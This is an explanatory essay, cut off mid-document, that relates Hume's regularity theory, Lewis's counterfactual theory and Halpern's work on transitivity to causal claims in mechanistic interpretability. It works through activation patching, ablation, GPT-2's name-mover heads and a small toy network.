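# Hume, Pearl, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines: the theories of causation behind claims about the inside of neural networks

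## What a causal claim about a neural network says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights automatically, so the developers know how they trained a network without knowing how it works. Researchers in the field look inside the trained network and report what its parts do, for example that one part copies a name or that another makes the model refuse a request.

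*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports are causal claims, because saying that a part "mediates" or "controls" a behaviour means saying that it influences that behaviour. Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about what such claims mean, and what evidence they need, long before anyone made them about neural networks.

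### A network as a chain of functions

At its simplest a network is a chain of functions, each of which takes the result of the one before. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one like this:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and Y is the output. H₁ and H₂ are the lists of numbers, called activations, that the two layers in between produce. Each position in a list is a unit, or neuron. A unit typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

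Current language models are mostly transformers, a kind of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream. It starts as little more than an encoding of the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. If one leaves out some rescaling, the rule for layer ℓ, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in full, is:

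h′ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attention(h₍ℓ₋₁₎), then h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any layer is the sum of the first encoding and everything the layers have added since. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability that each token comes next.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in this rule works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, mixes what it extracts from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that it gives the word a large weight. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with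 12 heads each.

A claim may concern any component, whether a unit, a head, a whole layer or a direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations. A single number measures how strongly the current activations match the pattern, and researchers can read it, raise it or remove it. They use directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues explain. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers say carries out a task together.

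### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from recorded activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) uses this distinction to separate observing from intervening.

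An intervention sets an activation from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. One way to do this is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual level. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes what varies between the sentences, such as which name the component carries, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it carries a name at all. They were studying sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over those same sentences would have preserved the fact of the repetition, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

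Activation patching, or the interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input:

1. Run the network on a normal input and record the activations.
2. Run it on an altered input, for which the right answer is different.
3. Run it on the altered input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one from step 1 and let the rest of the run continue.
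4. Compare the output with the outputs of the first two runs.

The version in the list is called denoising. Researchers also copy in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the normal one, which is called noising, and the two effects can differ. For denoising, Asiaee gives a standard score, which is the patched result minus the altered result, divided by the normal result minus the altered result. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in the normal run and trails by 1 in the altered run. If patching one head gives it a lead of 2, the patch recovers (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or three quarters, of the normal behaviour.

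### Three claims

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In their account, three of these heads, the "name mover heads", copy the right name to the output.

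Two tests support the claim that these heads copy the name. In one, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three random names. For the three name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply. In the other, they calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. The claim needs both tests because the first is evidence about what the model would have answered if the head's contribution had been different, and the second is evidence about what the head would have contributed if it had attended to a different name.

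These heads may do more than copy names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all three as name copiers from their weights alone, but it also assigned them many other functions.

The second claim is about refusal. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Stated as a conditional, the claim is that if the activations had contained more of this direction, the model would have been more likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may be only one of several structures that represent refusal. This looks right, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. The conditional can still be true, since showing that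 one intervention works gives no evidence that others would fail.

The most ambitious of the three claims comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction by averaging how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. They claim that the model reasons with the concepts these directions stand for, including concepts it never puts into words.

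One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions of this form, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for so small a change, but the swap still failed to produce the predicted answer in 30% to 46% of trials.

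Exchanging the animals might work only because the "ant" direction has some "6" mixed into it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each exchange worked. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if its effect came only from the "6".

Another of their experiments shows why a causal claim should name the behaviour it is about. They gave the model passages in Spanish with four different tasks, and the direction for "Spanish" was about equally readable in all four. Exchanging it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted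 into the text. The same activation was a cause of the first two behaviours and made almost no difference to the other two.

All three claims, then, concern what would change if something else changed. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity at issue as a difference:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, z is the component, and z₁ is its normal activation. The "do" means that somebody has set z to z₂ instead of letting the network compute z₁. A claim is incomplete if it leaves out the input, the measure or the replacement value, as many do.

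### What is unusual about the object

In medicine or economics nobody has the equations, so people run experiments to find out which variables influence which. In a neural network the equations are known from the start. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) even argues that intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so only reproduces the known architecture. This is a fair point about which neurons are connected, but we still need an experiment or a calculation to find out how large an effect is and on which inputs it appears.

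Those experiments are unusually good. A researcher with access to the network can record every activation and set any of them to any value. Asiaee stresses that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so the same input and the same intervention always give the same activations and output. The researcher can also run the same input with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same morning.

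Exact repetition takes some care, because public services that run language models often return different results for the same prompt. According to an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025), the main cause is that the number of requests the server processes together varies. Somebody who runs the model on their own machine can keep that number fixed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, says that patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims". That seems correct for a single patched run, which differs from the unpatched run only in the patched value, so that value caused any difference in the output. But a claim like "This head copies names" covers far more than a single run, and it also assumes that the head is the right thing to describe.

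That choice is the difficult part. Mueller and colleagues note that one can treat the network's whole computation as its causal graph, with every unit as a node. That graph leaves nothing out but is far too large for anyone to understand, so researchers look for a smaller one. Its nodes could be units, heads, layers or directions. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible groups of units to choose from, and directions add more options.

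A causal claim about a network can also be made at different levels of description. One can describe the name task as heads adding lists of numbers to a stream, or as an algorithm in three steps: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) represents both the network and the hypothetical algorithm as causal models, so that one can intervene on each and compare the results. But the network's equations do not single out one algorithm as the right description, and several may fit.

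### A toy network

Real networks are too big to work through by hand. The following one has an input, three units and an output:

- **Input:** X is 0 or 1, equally often.
- **Main unit:** M = X. It copies the input.
- **Backup unit:** B = X(1 − M). It stays at 0 unless the input is 1 and M has failed to copy it.
- **Idle unit:** R = X. It also copies the input, but it has no outgoing connection.
- **Output:** Y = M + B.

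GPT-2 small contains something like the backup unit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the right name's lead shrank by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output began to do so.

The network has two normal runs:

| X | M | B | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Five positions and five questions

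The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that one event causes another when events like the second regularly follow events like the first. The philosopher David Lewis held that one event depends causally on another when it would not have happened without the other. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, represents a causal system as a set of equations and defines an effect by what happens to the other variables when someone outside the system sets one of them. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out when patterns of statistical independence in data reveal causal structure, even without an experiment. Atticus Geiger and colleagues built on Pearl's work when they brought causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm when matching interventions on the two have matching results.

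Applied to a network, these positions come apart on five questions:

- Can a researcher find the causes in a network just by recording its activity?
- Is a component a cause if the output stays the same when somebody removes it?
- When researchers force activations to values that the network might never produce by itself, do they learn what it does on its own?
- If more than one algorithm fits a network, is one of them the correct causal description?
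- How far do the results of an experiment reach beyond the inputs and interventions that the researchers tried?

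## Hume: causes as regular succession

Hume approached causation by asking what people mean when they say that two events are "necessarily connected", or that one had to follow the other. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he started from the general rule that every idea copies some impression. An impression is anything we sense or feel. So if we have an idea of necessity, we must at some point have had an impression of it, and he set out to find that impression.

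### One collision and many

Hume's standard case is one billiard ball rolling into another. We see that the balls touch and that the first moves before the second, and Hume could find no third relation between them. *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), gives a reason to think there is nothing more to see. If we could see the power in a cause, we could tell what it would do before we had ever watched it act, and we can't. An earlier section, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, gives the example of Adam on his first day. Even with perfect powers of reasoning, Adam could not have worked out from the look of water that it would suffocate him.

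Hume argued that we get no impression of necessary connection even when we decide to move an arm and seem to feel the power directly. His reasons were that a man whose arm has just become paralysed feels just as much in command of it, and that the will first moves muscles and nerves that most people know nothing about. We find out what our will can do by trying. If Hume is right, acting on a thing brings us no closer to seeing a necessary connection than watching it does.

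After seeing many collisions, we do say that the second ball had to move. The repetition has changed only the observer, who now expects the second ball to move as soon as the first one hits it. The balls are the same as before, and each collision is independent of the others. Hume took the observer's expectation to be the impression he was looking for, and concluded that necessity "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects".

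In the 1940s, the psychologist Albert Michotte thought he had refuted Hume's claim that we never perceive a connection between cause and effect. He showed people a moving object that stopped on reaching a second one, which then moved off, and they often reported seeing the first launch the second. Ichien and Cheng, in *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, point to another of his experiments, in which the second object was already moving to and fro before the first arrived. The two displays were identical from the moment of impact, but people no longer saw a launch in the second one. So the impression of causing depends on more than what happens at the impact, which supports Hume on where the impression comes from. It does not prove that the impact contains no connection, since people may miss a real one when the scene is busier.

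### Two definitions and a rewording

The *Treatise* argument ends in two definitions:

- **Constant conjunction:** a cause comes before its effect and touches it, and everything like the cause stands in the same relation to something like the effect.
- **The mind's passage:** a cause comes before its effect and touches it, and the thought of the one leads the mind to the thought of the other.

The two definitions don't always pick out the same causes. A regularity that nobody has noticed satisfies only the first, and somebody may expect one event to follow another where no regularity exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) mentions one way to reconcile them, by imagining an observer who knows everything and infers only in line with true regularities. The first definition led to what philosophers now call the regularity theory.

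In the *Enquiry*, Hume repeated the first definition without the requirement of contact. He then added, as if he were only rephrasing it, "where, if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This clause makes a different claim, because it concerns what would have happened without the first object, not just what always happens.

Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that regular succession and counterfactual dependence do not imply each other. The sun always rises after the cock crows, but it would have risen without the cock. A meteor plausibly killed the dinosaurs, which would have lived on without it, yet there is no regularity of meteors killing dinosaurs, and there are none left for another meteor to kill. A defender of the regularity definition could describe the event more broadly, as a large impact wiping out large animals. But that requires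 deciding which events count as alike, and the definition doesn't specify how.

Hume may have thought the two formulations were the same because of a rule in the *Treatise* that the same effect never arises from a different cause. If that were true, removing the cause would seem to remove the effect. But the rule is a generalisation about actual cases, and applying it to a case that never happened takes a further step. David Lewis later built his own theory on the added clause about what would have happened without the cause.

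### Did Hume deny that causes have powers?

Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought that objects have no powers or only that we can never know those powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stathis Psillos attributes the regularity theory to Hume, "give or take a bit", while Galen Strawson and John Wright are among those who read him differently. On their reading, he believed in real powers and denied only that we can form a proper idea of them.

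Both sides can quote Hume. He wrote that bread has "secret powers" that let it nourish us, and that nature hides them. Taken at face value, this means the powers exist. In the *Treatise* he was also willing to accept that objects have qualities we know nothing about, and did not mind if people called those qualities "power". But he added that people who mean more than this by the word do not understand what they are saying. I think these remarks fit together best if Hume left open whether hidden qualities exist and denied that our word "necessity" describes them.

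Hume's view that we learn about causes only from experience seems to hold for neural networks too, even though we can work out from a network's equations what a unit will do without running it. Hume answered a similar point about geometry and mechanics. He argued that we can use mathematics to apply a law of motion to a particular machine, but we know only from experience that bodies obey the law. In the same way, we know only from experience that a certain chip outputs 1 when it adds 1 and 0, even though we can prove by arithmetic that 1 + 0 = 1. This makes little practical difference, because nobody who studies networks doubts that the chips can add.

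### Eight rules for judging causes

If we cannot tell by looking at a thing what it will cause, then for all we know in advance anything may cause anything. Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, the next section of the *Treatise*, therefore gave eight rules for finding out:

1. The cause and the effect are next to each other in space and time.
2. The cause comes first.
3. The two always go together. He thought that this matters most.
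4. The same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect never has a different cause. One clear experiment can therefore settle a whole class of cases.
5. When different things have the same effect, they have it through some quality that they share.
6. When two similar things have different effects, the reason lies in whatever differs between them.
7. When an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces a part of the effect.
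8. When a thing exists for some time in full without the effect, it is not the whole cause.

These are rules for experimenters, and activation patching applies the sixth. The fifth applies to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they take over from the name movers, different heads produce the same answer, which seems to break the fourth rule. But both groups push the output towards the right name, and by the fifth rule that shared quality is the cause.

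Hume warned against extrapolating from a few experiments when using the seventh rule. Warmth gives pleasure, and less warmth gives less pleasure, but too much heat causes pain. Similarly, if slightly strengthening a direction in a network's activations makes a model refuse more often, researchers still have to test what a large increase does.

Hume thought his rules for judging causes and effects were hard to apply. Every phenomenon comes mixed with circumstances that may have nothing to do with it, so an experimenter has to remove them one at a time "by new experiments", and the same doubts apply to those experiments.

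### From tested cases to untested ones

The fourth rule extends what we found in the cases we have examined to all others of the same kind, and that step needs justification. The bread I ate yesterday nourished me, and I expect today's loaf to do the same because it looks the same. But the fact that yesterday's bread nourished me does not logically imply that today's will.

Hume considered the two kinds of argument that might justify the step from past experience to expectations about the future. The first is a proof, as in mathematics. It would have to show that the alternative is contradictory, but there is no contradiction in bread that stops nourishing people or in trees that flower in December. The second is an argument from experience, that such expectations have turned out right before and so will again. This is circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. The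 failure of both arguments is the problem of induction. Hume concluded that we take this step out of habit rather than because of any argument. He still thought people should learn from experience, and that only "a fool or madman" would propose that they stop.

Hume's problem of induction is partly reduced in a neural network, because an input that gave one result yesterday will give it again today as long as the hardware works. For new inputs, the problem is just as serious. Hume worried that loaves which look alike may be "only in appearance similar". Likewise, a researcher who has tested an attention head on a hundred thousand sentences about Mary and John has grouped those sentences by how they look to a person. The network may process the next one differently because of a rare name or an odd comma. The researcher can run the network on that sentence to check, but this doesn't establish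 how the network will process the sentences that remain untested.

Ichien and Cheng argue that using a causal inference in a new setting always requires assuming what they call causal invariance, which means that some causes work the same way there as where we learned about them. Their argument makes clear what a researcher has to assume, but it does not solve Hume's problem.

### The idle unit

The best-known objection to the regularity theory is that two things can regularly occur together although neither causes the other. Cocks crow before sunrise, for example, but don't cause it. A more common example is two effects of the same cause. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm, so storms regularly follow falling readings even though the readings don't cause them.

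In the toy network, the idle unit R and the output Y are such a pair, since both depend on the input X. Here are the two normal runs, followed by three in which somebody sets a unit by hand:

| Run | X | M | B | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

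In the normal runs, R and Y agree without exception:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) = 1 and P(Y = 1 | R = 0) = 0

No statistical association could be stronger, and a probe that read only R would predict the output perfectly. But R has no effect at all. Setting it to 1 when X is 0 leaves Y at 0, and setting it to 0 when X is 1 leaves Y at 1. In the notation for effects from the previous section:

m(x | R = x) − m(x | do(R = 1 − x)) = x − x = 0, for x = 0 and x = 1

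M and R have the same value in both normal runs, so under a theory that uses only those runs, either both are causes of Y or neither is.

Hume's requirement of contact may not exclude R. He meant nearness in space and time, and the computer may well store R right next to M. The requirement might exclude R if "contact" meant a connection that carries influence, but then the definition of a cause would already contain the notion of a cause.

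### Laws, INUS conditions and non-redundancy

In 1843 John Stuart Mill proposed that only regularities that are laws of nature count as causal. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the laws are the axioms and theorems of the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. This requirement excludes coincidences, but it does not exclude the agreement between R and Y. If we treat the network's equations as its laws, that agreement is a theorem, because M = X gives B = X(1 − X) = 0, and so Y = X = R.

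J. L. Mackie's version, from 1965 and 1974, is much better than the simple one. A cause, as summarized in the University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), is an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient for the effect. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. The three together were sufficient, and the short circuit was a necessary part of the combination because flammable material without a sprinkler does not catch fire on its own. The combination was unnecessary because a dropped cigarette could also have started a fire.

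Mackie's account removes a defect of Hume's first definition, under which a short circuit could not cause a fire because most short circuits are not followed by fires. It also suits networks, where a unit may affect the output only when certain others are active. Strevens (2007) argues that the account also handles the standard cases of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, without the complicated amendments that counterfactual theories need. Baumgartner argues in *Regularity Theories Reassessed* that most objections raised since Mackie apply only to crude versions of the regularity theory.

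R still counts as a cause of Y under Mackie's definition, because R = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1 in the normal runs. The philosophers Andreas and Günther credit Baumgartner with the further requirement that the regularity contain nothing redundant. This requirement does not rule out R on the two normal runs, because "Y is 1 exactly when M is 1" and "Y is 1 exactly when R is 1" are both true and neither contains anything redundant.

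### Interventions as further observations

The result changes once we count all five runs in the table as observations. M = 1 still guarantees Y = 1, but R = 1 no longer does, because in the third run R is 1 and Y is 0. Over every combination of values we could set for X, M and R, Y is 1 exactly when X is 1 or M is 1. Adding R to this rule would make it either false or needlessly long. The rule includes X because the backup unit makes Y 1 when X is 1 and M is not.

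A regularity theorist can therefore reply that intervening just gives us more regularities to observe. If we set R to 1 several times and Y does not follow, we conclude that R is not a cause of Y. Hume's remarks about the will support this reply, since he held that we learn the results of our own actions by experience, like everything else.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the best modern version of this reply. He defines an "intervention" as a way of producing something that breaks its correlation with the other causes of the result and disturbs nothing else. Ordinary actions often fail this test. For example, rich parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children would do better in exams anyway, so the correlation between expensive schools and exam results overstates the schools' effect. Comparing only families of equal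 wealth would remove this distortion. Papineau sees talk of interventions as a technical way of describing such comparisons.

He does not think that causation is nothing but correlation, however. Contraceptive pills can raise the risk of blood clots directly and lower it by preventing pregnancies, which also cause clots. If the two effects happened to cancel exactly, the pills would cause clots without any overall correlation. So he looks for the regularity one level down, in the laws that generate the correlations. Suppose that body weight W and anxiety A both affect blood pressure H:

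W = e₁, A = e₂, H = aW + bA + e₃

The e terms stand for everything else that affects each quantity, and they are statistically independent of one another. Algebra alone does not make H the effect, because one can rewrite the equations with H first:

H = ae₁ + be₂ + e₃, W = H/a − (b/a)e₂ − e₃/a

Both versions describe the same facts, but in the second, the leftover terms for H and W both contain e₂ and e₃, so they are not independent. According to Papineau, X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y, directly or through intermediate steps, in a system of exact laws whose leftover terms are independent. He calls this "a return to a regularity theory of causation". It improves greatly on Hume's version because it gets the direction of causation from the laws, without assuming that causes come before their effects in time.

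The toy network is a hard case for it. There is no randomness inside the network, so M and R have no leftover terms, and we could just as well write R = e, X = R, M = R and Y = R. This system has only one leftover term, so the independence requirement is trivially met, and R comes out as the cause of everything else. Papineau is aware that such rival systems exist, and says that we can reject some of them because they do not fit into larger systems with more quantities. We can reject this one if we add a quantity that varies R on its own, because X = R is then false. But nothing in the network's normal operation varies R on its own, so a researcher has to do it.

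Suppose the toy network runs a few thousand times before somebody deletes it, and in every run where R was 1, Y was also 1, even though R has no outgoing connections and so had no effect on Y. A regularity theorist can appeal to other networks, in which units without outgoing connections never made a difference, and treat that as the law. This is good enough for the toy network because we can see that the connection is missing. But an attention head in a transformer is connected to later parts of the model, so no general law of this kind can tell us whether it affected a particular answer. For that, we need to know what the answer would have been if the head had done something else, even if nobody ever ran that case.

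## Counterfactual dependence: what would have happened without the cause

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) abandoned regularities and based his theory on the clause Hume had added to his first definition, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. He objected that under regularity theories a side effect, like the idle unit R, can count as a cause, and an effect can even count as the cause of its own cause. Philosophers had mostly neglected Hume's clause because they had no good account of when a claim about what would have happened is true. By 1973 several such accounts existed, including one of Lewis's own.

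### Closest possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Lewis ranks worlds by how much they resemble the actual one overall, both in their particular facts and in their laws of nature. "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (If A is impossible, the statement counts as true automatically.)

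The statement "If Ann had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the worlds where she drops it and it survives differ from ours in more than the drop. In those worlds, somebody has laid a thick carpet, for example, or the glass is made of steel. Lewis didn't say exactly how to weigh one kind of similarity against another. He thought that similarity between worlds really is vague, and that causation is vague as a result.

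An event E depends causally on a distinct event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and E would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events actually happened, only the second condition needs checking. The first is already true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.

On this theory, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An event c causes an event e if they are linked by a chain of events, from c to e, in which each event depends on the one before. Lewis introduced chains partly to handle cases where a backup would have produced the effect anyway. He also held that causation must be transitive, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e.

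Lewis's theory covers only particular events. He pointed out that a general statement such as "events of kind C cause events of kind E" is ambiguous. It can mean that some C causes some E, that every E has a C among its causes, or that every C causes an E. "This head causes the right answer" is ambiguous in the same way, and an experiment that supports one reading may not show whether the others are true.

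### No reasoning backwards

In the earlier example of the barometer and the storm, one could argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have been low, and so there would have been no storm. The storm would then depend on the barometer. Philosophers call reasoning from an effect back to its cause "backtracking".

Requiring causes to come before their effects would not help, since the barometer does fall before the storm. Lewis instead argued that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would still have been low, the barometer would have been faulty, and the storm would still have come. A faulty barometer is a smaller departure from what actually happened than a change in the weather, because a barometer is small and delicate by comparison. Lewis admitted that people sometimes speak the other way, as in "that would have been because the pressure was higher", and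 ruled this out only when the question is what caused what.

In a deterministic world, if a barometer that fell had instead stayed up after exactly the same past, a law of nature would have been violated. Lewis accepted this because, if the laws had to hold without exception, any difference in the present would require a different past all the way back. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) he called the violation a small "miracle". The imagined world matches ours until just before the event, when a local violation of our laws prevents it, and our laws apply again from then on.

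Lewis's approach gives the right answer for the idle unit. On input 1, a backtracker would say that if R had been 0, X would have been 0 and so would Y. Lewis would keep X at 1 and set R to 0 despite its rule, which leaves Y at 1.

### An ablation as a small miracle

Lewis wrote about barometers and battles, so the comparison with an ablation is only explanatory, but it is close. The run is normal up to the chosen component. The ablation then sets that component's activation to a value the weights would not have given it, which corresponds to Lewis's miracle. The same weights compute everything downstream. Backtracking cannot happen, because the program has already computed the earlier activations and does not revise them.

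The comparison is weaker on what it means for a cause to be absent. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, noted that when we imagine an event not happening, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", not replaced by something that just barely fails to be that event. Setting an activation to zero looks like such an excision, but zero may be an unusual signal to later layers. The researcher has to choose between zero, an average and a value from another input, and the theory gives no rule for choosing.

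### Causation as influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about cases with backups led Lewis to revise his theory in lectures first published in 2000. He had originally considered only whether the effect would have happened without the cause. He now considered whether, when and how it would have happened under a range of changes to the cause. C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have led to corresponding alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. Lewis compared this to finding out how a complicated machine is connected by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles. In the revised theory, C causes E if a chain of such influences runs from C to E.

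Researchers do much the same when they strengthen and weaken a direction by several amounts and record the output each time. The choice of a zero point also matters less here, because the alterations do not have to include removing the cause entirely.

But almost everything has some slight influence on an event. The gravity of a distant planet, for example, slightly changes the path of a thrown rock, and so the exact way a bottle shatters. Lewis replied that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore negligible influences. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, added that whether something counts as a cause also depends on which alterations we consider too distant to take seriously. Researchers who study neural networks face both problems. Many components shift the logits a little, so researchers have to decide how large an effect must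 be, and over what range of values, for a component to count as a cause.

### What interpretability took from Lewis

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research takes the counterfactual theory for granted and often ignores its pitfalls. When researchers call a method "causal", they usually mean that it changes an input or an activation and then measures the output. In line with this, Mueller and colleagues, in their survey, describe a 2020 method by Vig and colleagues as an application of Lewis's theory and of Pearl's measures of effect size. The method scored neurons and attention heads by their causal importance and helped to popularise such work.

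Interpretability research has mostly borrowed only half of Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. Methods for finding circuits often require that ablating each component in the circuit change the output. This treats dependence as necessary for causation, which Lewis denied from the start. As a result, Mueller notes, tests on one component at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other, and they have problems whenever dependence is not transitive.

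### The hiker and the boulder

In an example Hitchcock took from a draft by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived the boulder without ducking. But the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

The toy network contains the same pattern. On input 1, the normal values are M = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1.

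- If M had been 0, B would have been 1. So B depends on M.
- If B had been 1 with M still at 1, Y would have been 2. So Y depends on B.
- If M had been 0, Y would have been 0 + 1 = 1, as before. So Y does not depend on M.

M adds 1 to the output directly and takes 1 away by keeping the backup unit inactive, so the two effects cancel. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives an example he credits to Richard Scheines. Hot weather raises the body's temperature, which triggers the processes that bring it back to normal, but nobody would say that the weather caused the normal temperature.

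Counterfactual dependence can also fail to pass along a chain of events when no opposing effects cancel out. In a story by Michael McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he uses his left to press the button that sets off his bomb. The bite changed which hand he used, but the explosion depended on his pressing the button with either hand, so it did not depend on the bite.

### When dependence carries through

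Halpern worked out conditions under which, if B depends on A and C depends on B, C must also depend on A. He stated them for a single fixed context, in which everything determined outside the model stays the same.

Halpern's more general condition is that some change to the first variable changes the middle one, and that these two changes together change the last. In billiards, without the shot, the first ball stays still, and with neither the shot nor the first ball's movement, the next ball stays still too. Halpern proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

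He also gave two requirements that are together sufficient but not necessary. First, the first variable must be able to bring about every value the middle one can take. Second, every causal path from the first variable to the last must run through the middle one. For example, a student's top grade gets her into Cornell, which makes her move to Ithaca. Her grade affects where she lives only through the university that admits her. The toy network fails the second requirement because M also feeds Y directly. The dog bite fails the first because neither a bite nor its absence would have stopped the terrorist from pressing the button.

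Mueller thinks that these conditions will rarely hold between small parts of a network. If one layer of n neurons lies between two others, there are n paths from a neuron before it to a neuron after it, and with k such layers there are nᵏ. It would be surprising if all of these paths ran through one neuron or one attention head. This argument is strong, but Mueller's argument against the more general condition is weaker. It is that so many neurons feed into the middle one that no single neuron is likely to fix its value. In Halpern's setting, however, the input stays the same, so once somebody sets the first neuron, the network's equations fix the middle one. It remains uncertain whether the output changes.

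Mueller suggests that a chain would be transitive if its middle link were the entire residual stream after a layer, since all later computation has to go through it. This meets the requirement about paths but not the one about values. A single neuron can change the stream in only a few of the ways it can vary, and the output may depend on others, so transitivity can still fail as it does in the dog-bite example.

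The effects in these examples are all-or-nothing, while effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller argues that the problem remains, because a chain of large effects need not produce a large effect overall. Suppose that raising A by 1 raises B by 0.4, and raising B by 1 raises the output by 0.4. Raising A by 1 then raises the output by only 0.16 through B. A researcher who discards effects below 0.3 will keep both links but conclude that A has no effect on the output. A second path with the opposite sign could shrink the total effect further.

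### Could causation be transitive anyway?

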